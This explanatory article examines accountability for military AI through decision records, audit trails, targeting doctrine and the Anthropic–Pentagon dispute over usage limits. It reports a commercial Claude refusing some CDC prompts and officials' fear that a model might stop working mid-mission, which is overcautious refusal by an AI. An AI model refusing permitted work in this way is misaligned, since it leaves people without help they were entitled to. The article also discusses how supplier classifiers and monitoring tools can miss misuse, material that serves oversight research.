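# Accountability for military AI through decision records and built-in auditing

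## What is process-based accountability in military AI?

Process-based accountability in military AI is a way of making armed forces answer for uses of force in which software played a part. Reviewers judge commanders and institutions by how they authorised, checked and recorded a decision, as well as by its outcome. The approach covers autonomous weapons, which attack without a further human decision, and decision-support software, which finds or ranks targets for a human to approve. It depends on rules the military sets before an operation and records its systems produce during it.

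Suppose that a commander in a brigade headquarters receives a target from such software. The system has combined drone video with phone signals and marked a house as an enemy command post, with a confidence score. The commander approves, an aircraft strikes the house, and the people killed turn out to be a family. Months later, an investigator has to judge what the commander did. The strike destroyed the house, the supplier has since updated the model, and the commander remembers only a screen and having very little time. In 2026, an article on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, described commanders in a similar position, who have ninety seconds to decide and must answer for AI-derived recommendations that they neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit. An investigator from outside the military has even less to work with. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law points out that outsiders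 have limited access to the military information that an independent assessment needs.

### Who answers, to whom and for what

The usual definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union. Bovens describes a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the case of the house, the commander is an actor, and the forum might be a superior officer, a court martial, an inspector general or a parliamentary committee. These bodies want different information and apply different criteria, so a commander cleared by a court may still lose the command.

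Consequences can be informal, and somebody other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for instance, often has no power to punish. But Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. He also does not count transparency as accountability, because publishing a file obliges nobody to scrutinise it. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, applies the distinction to military AI by separating traceability, a technical property that allows people to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which attaches to a person who must answer for what happened. On Filler's account, an audit trail provides the evidence for calling the commander to account and does not absolve the commander.

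It is often hard to say which human being that is. An analyst may have set the confidence threshold, a lawyer may have advised, engineers trained the model, and a senior officer accepted it into service. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and lists four ways for a forum to deal with it: hold the organisation liable, hold the person at the top liable for everyone, hold any member liable for the whole, or hold each person liable for their own contribution. Bovens thinks the last is morally the most adequate. It also demands the most evidence, since the forum has to find out who did what. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) warn that an autonomous weapon's behaviour is likely to reflect choices by many people, from its designers to its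 users, and that similar difficulties can arise with decision-support systems.

The forum must also decide what the actor has to answer for. Under outcome-based accountability, the investigator asks who caused the family's deaths. Process-based accountability instead examines whether the commander had the power to approve that strike, what the system displayed, and what the commander did to check it. The two approaches often reach the same answer, but they can differ when a careful commander is unlucky or a careless one is lucky. For example, a commander who approves forty nominations unread has a perfect record by outcome if all forty happen to be real command posts. Only a review of the process would catch the problem before an unread approval led to a wrong strike.

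People can meet the process standard by faithfully following a bad procedure. Bovens warns that too much emphasis on integrity and control can produce a proceduralism that stops organisations from reflecting on what they do. Filler fears something worse, a "moral car wash" in which confidence scores and layers of validation let leaders feel that violence was technically authorised and so not fully their responsibility. Outcomes therefore still matter. If civilians keep dying while the paperwork is always in order, that is evidence against the procedure. Psychologists have separately tested whether people decide better when they expect to justify their process.

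### Authority, limits and records

Traceable authority is one of the things a process standard measures conduct against. For any attack, a reviewer should be able to name the person who had the power to order it and trace that power back to whoever delegated it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Australian defence policy requires each AI-enabled function to have an identifiable Accountable Officer, who answers for its actions, outcomes and decisions, and nobody can transfer that accountability to a technology. The paper proposes to go further and tie each system to a legal instrument that names the officer and the scope of the delegated authority. A handover to another officer would take effect only when recorded as an amendment to the instrument. In the case of the house, the investigator would at least not have to argue about whose decision it was.

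Operating limits are the written bounds on a system's use, such as the types of target, the area, the duration and the conditions for stopping. They matter more as machines get faster, because a person who cannot intervene during an attack can still decide beforehand what the machine may do. Filler describes responsibility as shifting to earlier decisions about rules of engagement, constraints and authorisation. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point goes further, placing the main point of control at the design of a system rather than at the moment of decision. That seems too strong if it makes anyone less careful at the moment of decision, since limits only cover the conditions that somebody foresaw. Filler gives the example of an algorithm that learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile. In the countryside the same behaviour may be ordinary civilian life, but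 the algorithm will keep flagging it.

The way a system is used also changes over time. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, cite Project Maven, a US system that began as a tool for analysing video and that operators later used for targeting. Written limits on use let a reviewer notice such a change and give them a reason to ask whether anyone approved it.

A decision record links a particular strike to the authority and limits that applied to it. It stores what people knew, what the system recommended, who decided, when, and under which authority. Others must be able to check the record, or it is only the commander's own account stored in a database. Davit Khachatryan, writing on the legal duties of attackers, counts tamper-resistant records of every input and decision among effective precautions because they let people reconstruct failures and learn from them.

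An ordinary military inquiry into a strike gathers evidence after something has gone wrong, from whatever video, messages and memories survive. Audit-by-design means building the system so that it routinely records what a later reviewer will need for every decision, including those that nobody yet has reason to question. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* (2026), an article about automated decisions in military space systems, calls auditability "a design property, not an overlay". It notes that ordinary logs capture what happened but rarely which alternatives the system scored and set aside, or under what authority it acted. A military cannot fill this gap later by asking a second model to explain the first, because the explanation may be plausible without being true. Rerunning the software may not help either if the supplier has replaced the model since the strike and nobody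 noted the version.

For these reasons Assaad and Dorsey want requirements for explainability and auditability in place from the design stage, and consider models whose reasoning nobody can examine ill-suited to military decisions. Filler is less concerned about opacity, and argues that human decisions under fire have always been opaque and that a machine can keep a more objective record of the information considered and the options rejected than a tired officer can. Both positions are reasonable, but Filler's advantage appears only where somebody has specified the records in advance. Even then, a log can show that the commander opened the imagery and pressed "approve" after eighty seconds, but not whether the commander thought about the decision.

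### Weapons that attack and software that advises

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It matches its sensor readings against a target profile that people programmed in advance. It need not contain AI; Blanchard and Bruun note that some classifications include landmines. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a human to approve. Autonomous weapons operate at the attack stage of the targeting cycle, while decision-support systems can shape that stage and the steps before and after it, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage.

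If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. The user made the legal assessment before switching the weapon on, perhaps hours before the attack. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether the user could reasonably foresee and control what the weapon would do, and whether the assessment still held when it fired. A long mission in a place where civilians come and go makes that doubtful.

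With decision support, a mistaken identification does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, so the reviewer looks at whether that person had the time, information and authority to reject the recommendation. Blanchard and Bruun point to the speed of the work and to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Together these can turn the human into a passive approver, which in effect makes the software an autonomous weapon. The relevant choices may also have been made much earlier in the process, for example in setting the rule that put the house on a list.

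Some equipment can operate either manually or automatically. The American Patriot air-defence missile, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. The accountability question depends on the mode, so a reviewer needs to know which one was on and who chose it.

### Why the law asks what the commander knew

Process matters under international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict. Not every civilian death violates this law, and lawyers assess the attacker's decision on the information reasonably available at the time. The best-known source of this principle is the Hostages case, in which an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic and other German generals.

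Rendulic commanded an army retreating from Finland into northern Norway in late 1944. His troops destroyed housing, bridges and ports across the province of Finnmark to hinder a Soviet pursuit, but the Soviets did not pursue them to the extent anticipated. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the tribunal conceded that, in retrospect, there may well have been no military necessity for the destruction. But it said it had to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Soviet troops could have come by land or sea, and cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible, so Rendulic could honestly have concluded that the destruction was urgent. The judges acquitted him on that part of the charge.

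Nobuo Hayashi's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Lieber Institute, 2023) summarises the current position on what lawyers call the Rendulic rule: a mistake must be both honest and objectively reasonable, and an attacker who errs after failing to check the available information has acted unreasonably. *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* (Piątkowski, 2013) connects the rule with air attacks based on intelligence that later proves outdated or false, which is close to the case of the house. How much checking is reasonable depends on the circumstances. A Chatham House paper on proportionality (2018) notes that the information reasonably available for a deliberately planned attack differs greatly from what is available in the heat of battle, though the same rules apply to both.

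The family's deaths alone therefore cannot establish a violation, and the investigator must also reconstruct what the commander knew and could have found out. The Rendulic case shows the risk of doing this without good records. Hayashi reports that historians who went back to documents from 1944 found that Rendulic thought some destruction necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region. That plan came largely from the Nazi occupation authorities, who had political motives, and Hitler ordered it on 28 October. At trial, the prosecutors left inconsistencies in the testimony unchallenged, and the judges seem to have accepted Rendulic's account of the military situation at face value. A rule that protects honest error also protects a plausible account invented afterwards, unless the forum has evidence from the time to check it against.

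AI makes it harder to apply the part of the test that concerns what information was available to the commander. A targeting system may hold a report of children at the house that never reached the commander's screen, and it is then unclear whether that report counts as available. Hayashi raises the general question for future warfare but does not answer it. Without a record that separates what the system held from what it displayed, the question could hardly arise, though such a record would not settle the law.

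The Hostages judgment also bears on command responsibility, the liability of commanders for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Reports reaching Wilhelm List's headquarters described the unlawful killing of thousands of people in reprisals. The tribunal held that a commander cannot plead ignorance of such reports, and must demand fuller ones if they are inadequate. *The Hostages Trial*, an extract in the ICRC casebook, also includes the acquittal of Hermann Foertsch, a chief of staff who certainly knew of unlawful acts but had no command authority in the field and had taken no proven part in them. Similarly, a stream of reports about bad nominations by software could put a senior commander on notice, but the reviewer would still have to establish who had the power to act on those reports.

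A state is also responsible for violations by its armed forces and owes reparation for them, whether or not a court convicts any individual. Neither the state nor the commander can transfer responsibility to a machine.

### From flight recorders to AI

Engineers built record-keeping into dangerous machines before modern AI existed. Commercial aircraft carry flight data recorders that capture several types of data every second. Industries such as nuclear power follow IEC 61508, a basic functional safety standard, and such standards often define in detail which audit trails an application needs. Engineers must be able to trace a safety requirement through the design to the test that checked it, so they start keeping records well before any accident.

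*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made an influential early case for bringing audit trails to AI. It defined an audit trail as a traceable log of steps in a system's operation, and potentially in its design and testing, and observed that AI systems lacked one. It asked standards bodies to work with industry and academia on audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses, and acknowledged trade-offs between efficiency, completeness and protection against tampering. The proposal covered AI development in general and did not address operators who might want to keep the log secret from an enemy.

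National security agencies joined the discussion at about the same time. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, published a first set of recommended practices in July 2020 and an updated set with its final report in March 2021. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) grouped these practices under five headings, including accountability and governance. They wanted to turn high-level principles, which the Department of Defense had adopted in 2020, into steps an engineer or a commander could carry out.

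Both documents are now historical, and civilian regulators have since taken up the idea. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, which calls for records that support oversight and investigation, and Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires automatic logging in high-risk systems. The Space Review's article says the European provisions cover hiring tools and credit scoring, while no standing equivalent applies to a system that recommends which weapon to use against which target. It attributes this gap to nobody having raised the question, not to a judgement that military systems need less traceability.

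## Why can nobody watch the whole battlefield?

Records matter partly because nobody can watch every AI-assisted attack as it happens and step in when one goes wrong. Operators have video feeds, headquarters have maps that update by the minute, and residents film explosions on their phones, but each sees only part of the war. The reasons for a decision, which an investigator most needs to know, are hard to see from any of these positions.

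### Inside the chain of command

A weapon's operator is usually the closest observer and depends on a radio link. An enemy can jam the link with noise on the same frequencies. A force may also choose radio silence, because an enemy can locate a transmitter. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, describes autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine, where fairly basic jamming easily foiled them. One remedy is to make the weapon rely less on the link, and the Pentagon is investing heavily in drones that can keep striking targets after losing contact with their operators. This helps the military but makes accountability harder, since the weapon may attack when nobody can see what it is doing. If it destroys itself on impact, it also destroys any record still on board.

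Operators of decision-support software may not see why it recommends a target, even when their connection is good. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that they may receive target nominations and risk assessments without understanding how the software generated them. For the house in the previous section, the operator sees a marker and a confidence score, but perhaps not how much of the score came from a single phone.

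A commander sees less of each strike but more of the whole battle, mostly through software that merges many sources. According to Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026), systems made by the American company Palantir combine satellite images, drone feeds, radar, thermal imaging and ground reports into one picture for Ukrainian forces. Somebody has to choose which data to include, how to weigh them and what to highlight as urgent. The article distinguishes operational visibility, which is what users can see of the battlefield, from process visibility, which is what anyone can see of how that picture was made. Software can improve operational visibility without improving process visibility. A commander with a clean map may be better informed than one with many contradictory reports, but will find it harder to notice what the software left out. The article includes no measurements,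 so it does not establish how often this leads to mistakes.

Higher headquarters can compare units and collect reports over weeks, so it is well placed to notice, for example, that a system keeps nominating the same kind of wrong building. But when every level reads from the same database, agreement between levels is weak evidence, because one outdated entry will look correct on every screen. Headquarters may also lack information that the supplier treats as proprietary. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor how some systems perform. Some of what headquarters misses is also due to staffing choices. Just Security reports that the Trump administration has significantly cut resources for civilian harm assessments and after-action reviews.

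### Legislatures, other states and investigators

Classification is the main barrier for a legislature. Some of it is necessary, since a published target list would warn the targets, and an account of how software recognises a missile launcher would help an enemy disguise one. But according to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon often hides from Congress and the public even which types of AI system it is adopting, how well they work and whether their use complies with the law of war. Its inventories of AI systems are secret. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis of American military AI, adds that non-disclosure clauses may prevent companies from explaining how the military has deployed their models.

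Information does come out, though often by accident. In June 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated in a sworn declaration that a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to targeting work in the Iran war. According to Just Security, the declaration was filed in a lawsuit against xAI, Grok's maker. The same article says a journalist's book, published in March 2026, revealed that the military used the Maven Smart System, its main AI targeting platform, in the 2019 operation that killed the leader of Islamic State. Some members of Congress may have heard about these uses in secret briefings, but they could not have debated them in public.

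A state that arms a partner can count the weapons it delivers and check where they are. But according to Small Wars Journal, these checks do not show how a private platform influenced what the partner's officers saw as a threat. A rival state sees even less. Its satellites may detect a launch and later a crater, but a drone steered by a person and a drone that picks its own target can look identical from above.

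Outside investigators work mainly from evidence of a strike's effects. Airwars, a British non-profit that documents civilian harm, collects local news, social media posts, photographs and witness accounts. Such investigators can often establish when and where a strike happened, who died, and sometimes which weapon hit. Residents may also know things that no sensor recorded, such as who lived in a house. But the party that controls the ground decides who may enter. According to Associated Press reporting that Fudan University cites, experts used footage of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to identify a munition as probably an American Tomahawk missile, but no independent organisation could reach the site. Even access to the site would not have shown them which database entry led to the strike.

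### What a supplier can see

The company that built a model knows a great deal about how it behaves, and is often well placed to notice misuse when the model runs on the company's own servers. The commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, for example, has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. On a classified military network, the company loses nearly all of its ability to detect misuse and intervene.

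The most detailed account comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists undisputed facts about Claude Gov, a version for national security users that the Pentagon has used since March 2025. Once Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company cannot alter the model, shut it down or read users' prompts. A monitoring tool gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. The usage policy, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, is purely contractual, and Anthropic has no technical means to enforce it. The company also has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model.

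Anthropic could therefore write a limit into a contract without being able to tell whether anyone kept to it. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says that "to the best of our knowledge" its restrictions had not affected a single government mission. That qualification matters a lot because the company cannot see the missions. An inspector general could still use the risk scores to choose which prompts to examine, provided that someone inside government has that job.

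### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. It argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, objected that the restrictions made the model unpredictable. He worried that Claude might figure out what operators were doing during a mission and stop working (Defense One, 2026).

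At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "veto power" over the department, and gave it until 27 February to accept. That day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to address sabotage by adversaries. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

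Michael's worry had some basis. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix the problem. A refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. But refusals come from the model's earlier training, and they can happen without Anthropic watching its customer or anyone there knowing. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael went further and warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model in the middle of operations. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that by August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access.

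Another point against Anthropic in the memorandum was that its leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. Michael later explained that this referred to a comment by an unnamed executive to a software vendor. The government's record does not show what the executive was worried about, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. If a question to a business partner can count as evidence of a security risk, other suppliers have a good reason to avoid asking such questions.

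Anthropic did not want a role in operational decisions either. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that no private company should have one, and that the two exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". A contract can draw this distinction, but a company that sees no operations cannot verify even a high-level limit, because whether a weapon was fully autonomous on a particular day is an operational fact. On the facts in the court order, Anthropic could not find out from its own systems whether the military had used Claude in a particular strike.

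The courts have so far split. On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation made under one law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under another law. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the judges also found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. It adds that the Pentagon may continue removing Claude from its systems.

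That fear can stand even if Anthropic cannot access a delivered model, because the company still trains the next one. As the existing safeguard, cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. These tests may miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, but that is true of any supplier's model. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, with the petition still undecided, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. A win would remove the label but would not let Anthropic see how the military uses its models.

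### What other companies agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's announcement and kept more control over its models. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the military uses the models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field. The company runs its own safety measures, including classifiers, which are programs that check how the model is used for signs of forbidden activity. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says this setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, including a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

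This is a much better view than Anthropic had. A classifier might well flag a request to steer a drone towards a target, but it would be less able to detect how an answer is used afterwards. A list of probable command posts could go to an analyst who checks each one, or straight into another program, and the exchange with the model might look the same in both cases.

The contract is also narrower than the red line. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". To detect a breach, OpenAI would have to know which policy applied and whether a human was in fact in control. A project that Toh and Ayoub mention shows the difficulty. For a Pentagon contest on drone swarms, a team led by the software company Applied Intuition plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into machine-readable instructions.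 This could count as translation or as directing weapons, and a classifier with access only to the words cannot distinguish the two.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. That is a real threat, since Defense One's sources thought replacing Claude could take the Pentagon a year or more. But ending a contract is a commercial remedy, and it does not make anyone answer to a body that can question them. The employees who might notice a breach also hold security clearances, which would presumably stop them from describing it in public.

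Google's position is less clear. Fudan University cites a Reuters report from April 2026 that Google had signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly states that the Pentagon should not use the systems for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. A company could have the right to inspect logs without the power to stop a mission, but nothing in that account suggests that Google obtained that right.

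On 1 May, the Department of War (the administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense) announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" and does not mention any right for the companies to monitor or audit that use. Oracle (2026) described its own agreement as being "for lawful use" and also announced no monitoring. The contracts may contain more than the announcements, and OpenAI may have kept its February terms. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still finalising the details.

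How much each of the eight companies can verify therefore depends largely on where its model runs. A company that hosts the model can at least measure how much the military uses it and may be able to screen the content. A company that hands over a copy is in Anthropic's position. The department says it wants several suppliers so as not to depend on one. This is sensible procurement, but it also gives each supplier less power to insist on seeing how its model is used, because the Pentagon can turn to a competitor that does not ask.

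### Would continuous monitoring solve the problem?

A military could try to close all these gaps by streaming video from every strike, together with telemetry, the data a machine automatically sends about its own state, such as its position, mode and the commands it receives. Reviewers inside the force, or trusted ones outside it, could watch live or review the recordings later.

There is a good case for monitoring the whole battlefield. Someone watching live video can call off an attack when children walk into the yard, which no later review can do. Telemetry could settle whether a Patriot battery was in manual or automatic mode when it fired, and whether an operator's order to stop arrived in time. Continuous recording also captures things that nobody thought to log, and would make it harder for a commander to invent a story afterwards, which was the danger in the Rendulic case.

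But suppose an investigator has flawless video of the strike on the house. It shows two men carrying boxes inside, an explosion eleven minutes later, and then the bodies of a family. The footage would be the same whether the commander asked for a second source, received a mistaken confirmation and approved the strike in good faith, or pressed "approve" without reading anything. It would not show what military advantage the commander expected or how many civilians the commander thought were inside, and the law on proportionality depends on those expectations. Video also misses anything outside the frame or hidden under a roof.

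Live monitoring also depends on a communications link, which jamming or radio silence can cut, so it is most likely to fail where forces have most reason to use autonomous weapons. A stored recording avoids this problem if the machine survives. Volume is another difficulty. The declaration about Grok described 2,000 munitions in 96 hours, or roughly one every three minutes. A military could hire many reviewers or use software to select feeds for them, but software selection would give the reviewers a filtered picture too. Senior officers watching live feeds may also be tempted to intervene in strikes they had delegated, which makes it harder to say who made the decision.

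Monitoring the software itself comes closer to showing the reasons behind a decision. A log of prompts and answers shows what the user asked, what the model replied and whether the user followed up on a doubtful point. But users of GenAI.mil, the Department of War's general AI platform, generated tens of millions of prompts in five months, according to the department, so a reviewer would have to sample them or rely on risk scores like those in Claude Gov. The log would also miss spoken conversations and any doubts the operator didn't type.

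It also matters who does the watching. A company that could see every prompt would have a detailed picture of current operations, which an enemy would want to steal. The Pentagon therefore has a fair objection to giving a private supplier that much information, even if it trusts the supplier's motives. Small Wars Journal proposes that militaries preserve decision trails for appropriate authorities to review, without publishing sensitive wartime information. This addresses the security objection better than a live feed to the company would, but it lets the state under review choose the reviewer. If a weapon will be out of contact when it attacks, even a trusted reviewer can only examine the attack afterwards, and any control over it has to come from decisions people make before launch.

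## How are authority and limits set before an AI-assisted strike?

Armed forces settle much of a planned strike before anyone launches a weapon. They do this in the targeting cycle, which runs from setting aims, through choosing and striking targets, to assessing the result. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the cycle into six phases. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American equivalent, has nearly the same phases. So far, militaries have used AI for particular tasks within this cycle but have not automated all of it.

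### From political aims to a list of targets

The first phase produces the commander's guidance. In a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, approves the sets of targets that forces may consider, such as an enemy's air defences. It also approves the rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how units may use force. The rules can be stricter than the law of war but never more permissive. The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, then adds a targeting annex to the operation plan. The annex specifies who may validate targets and who may approve attacks on them. Planners could use AI even at this stage. According to CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown University study, decision-support tools can help with nearly any decision process that involves interpreting large amounts of varied data.

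The second phase is target development. If the house from the first section had been a planned target, analysts would have recorded what it was, where it was, what the enemy used it for and why it mattered, and added it to a list of candidate targets. Intelligence staff would have checked the evidence. A validation board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, chaired by the commander or a delegate, would then have decided whether the target was lawful and served the commander's aims. Validated targets go on the joint target list. If an attack needs special conditions, the target also goes on a restricted list, and the entry must give the exact restriction, how long it lasts and who may lift it.

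AI is well suited to finding candidate targets because the task requires comparing more data than analysts can read. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives the example of Israel's Habsora system, which reportedly checks whether a suspicious phone number is at a particular address before it raises an alert. Judging whether a source is credible is harder to automate. In the case of the house, software could correctly match a phone to the address, but the match would not show the board who else lives there.

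The second phase also adds to the no-strike list, which contains places that law or policy bars forces from attacking. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the American list, whose core categories include hospitals, schools, dams and refugee camps. Staff must compare the no-strike list with the target lists whenever either changes, and check every target against the latest version before an attack. If a place loses its protection, normally only the regional commander or a designated representative may remove it from the list, and the command must document the date, time and reason. There are exceptions for troops under fire, and for urgent strikes where intelligence confirms that the enemy is using the place. Software can run the comparison instantly, but this does not protect a school that is missing from the list or listed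 with the wrong coordinates.

### Estimating harm to civilians

In the third phase, staff match targets with weapons, estimate the harm to civilians and draft a priority list. AI tools reportedly help with the ranking. NATO uses the American method to estimate this harm. The 2015 instruction describes the method in detail, though a training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a newer edition from July 2024.

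An analyst starts by drawing a hazard area around the target. Its radius covers the reach of the weapon's main effects and the likely error in where the weapon lands. This error combines how far the weapon may miss its aimpoint with how far the target may be from its recorded position. The analyst squares both distances, adds them and takes the square root. For example, if the two errors stay within 6 and 8 metres 90 percent of the time, the combined error stays within 10 metres 90 percent of the time.

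If the hazard area contains no civilian buildings or other protected objects, the estimate is "low", and the method supports an attack under the conditions used in the calculation. Otherwise, the analyst moves up through as many as five levels, trying to shrink the area with a different weapon or a fuse that makes the bomb explode underground. At the fifth level, the analyst estimates how many civilians the attack would kill or injure. Under the 2015 instruction, if the estimate exceeded a set number, called the casualty cut-off value, the decision went to a higher authority, which could be the Secretary of Defense or the President.

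The Pentagon removed the cut-off value in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Defense Daily, says that setting such a figure requires people to discuss what civilian harm is acceptable before forces enter a region. A number is also easy to audit. But a commander might treat every estimate below it as permission, and the law contains no such threshold. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (Dorsey, 2025) argues more generally that relying too much on computational models can displace the judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal.

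The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the estimates are inexact and can quickly go out of date. The method leaves out weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions and people whose presence nobody can predict, such as drivers and pedestrians. According to a footnote, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. This matters a lot for AI because the calculation assumes that the target has been identified correctly. For the house, an analyst could have correctly estimated that no neighbour would be hurt, while counting the family inside as enemy staff.

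### Who may order the attack

In the fourth phase, the joint force commander approves, changes or rejects the draft list. The approved list is a formal order to the air, land and sea commands to engage the targets. NATO calls it imperative to keep formal records of decisions and the advice behind them, especially in the second and fourth phases.

The joint force commander cannot personally approve every attack, so the annex delegates engagement authority, the power to order an attack. A commander who receives this power may pass it further down if the annex permits. The delegation can depend on the type of target, the weapon and the expected harm to civilians. A colonel might be allowed to approve a strike on a radar in open country but have to refer one near a hospital to a general. Some targets need approval from national governments, however little civilian harm is expected.

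The fifth phase is execution. The air command, for instance, issues an air tasking order, and units plan their missions. Before they attack, they must positively identify the target by confirming that the object in front of them is the one on the list. In the sixth phase, staff assess the damage, track civilian casualties and recommend whether to attack again. Decision-support software can also help with assessment, but if it uses the same data that led to the house being misidentified, it may report the strike as a success.

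The process above is deliberate targeting, which is for targets that staff know about in advance. When a target appears unexpectedly, forces use dynamic targeting, which compresses the work into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. The same standards apply in principle, but staff may know less about the target. A forward observer or aircrew may estimate the civilian harm and report it by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded form of the method and say someone should document it.

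The commander with ninety seconds is in this second situation, and AI may make it more common. CSET cites media reports that the Maven Smart System was key to sustaining the fast pace of targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Some urgency comes from the enemy, such as when a missile launcher is about to move. But a force can also create its own urgency by generating targets faster than its staff can check them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions. That seems right, and it suggests the annex should also limit how many nominations one commander may approve in an hour.

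### When the weapon finds the target

An autonomous weapon removes the final human check of the particular target. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack and then crashes into it. The crew launches it into an area they have chosen, where it searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match without further human input. The match therefore serves as validation, approval and positive identification at once. People still make most of the choices, but earlier, when they choose the signals in the library, the area and the time of launch.

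Lawyers disagree about whether these earlier choices are enough. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests that the operator must complete this verification before activating the weapon, and holds that nobody may delegate legal assessments to a machine. Sari argues that the duty concerns the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it before the weapon has found that object. The same problem affects proportionality, because an attacker can only weigh the harm from an attack on a verified target. If Sari is right, a commander cannot finish the legal assessment when signing the launch order, and something else must complete it.

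Suppose a force launches one loitering munition against air-defence radars to clear a path for its aircraft. The order might contain the following terms.

| Part of the order | Terms | Who or what enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A named colonel signs after taking legal advice. The air commander has delegated to this colonel the authority to attack air-defence radars where the estimated civilian harm is low. | The launch crew, who need the signed order |
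| Target | One air-defence radar, of either of two listed types, while it is transmitting | Software that compares signals with the library |
| Area | A box of 10 km by 10 km, except within 500 metres of any site on the no-strike list | Software that checks positions on a map |
| Time | Two hours, from 06:00 to 08:00 | The munition's clock |
| Software | The program and signal library that testers and lawyers reviewed | A check before the munition arms itself |
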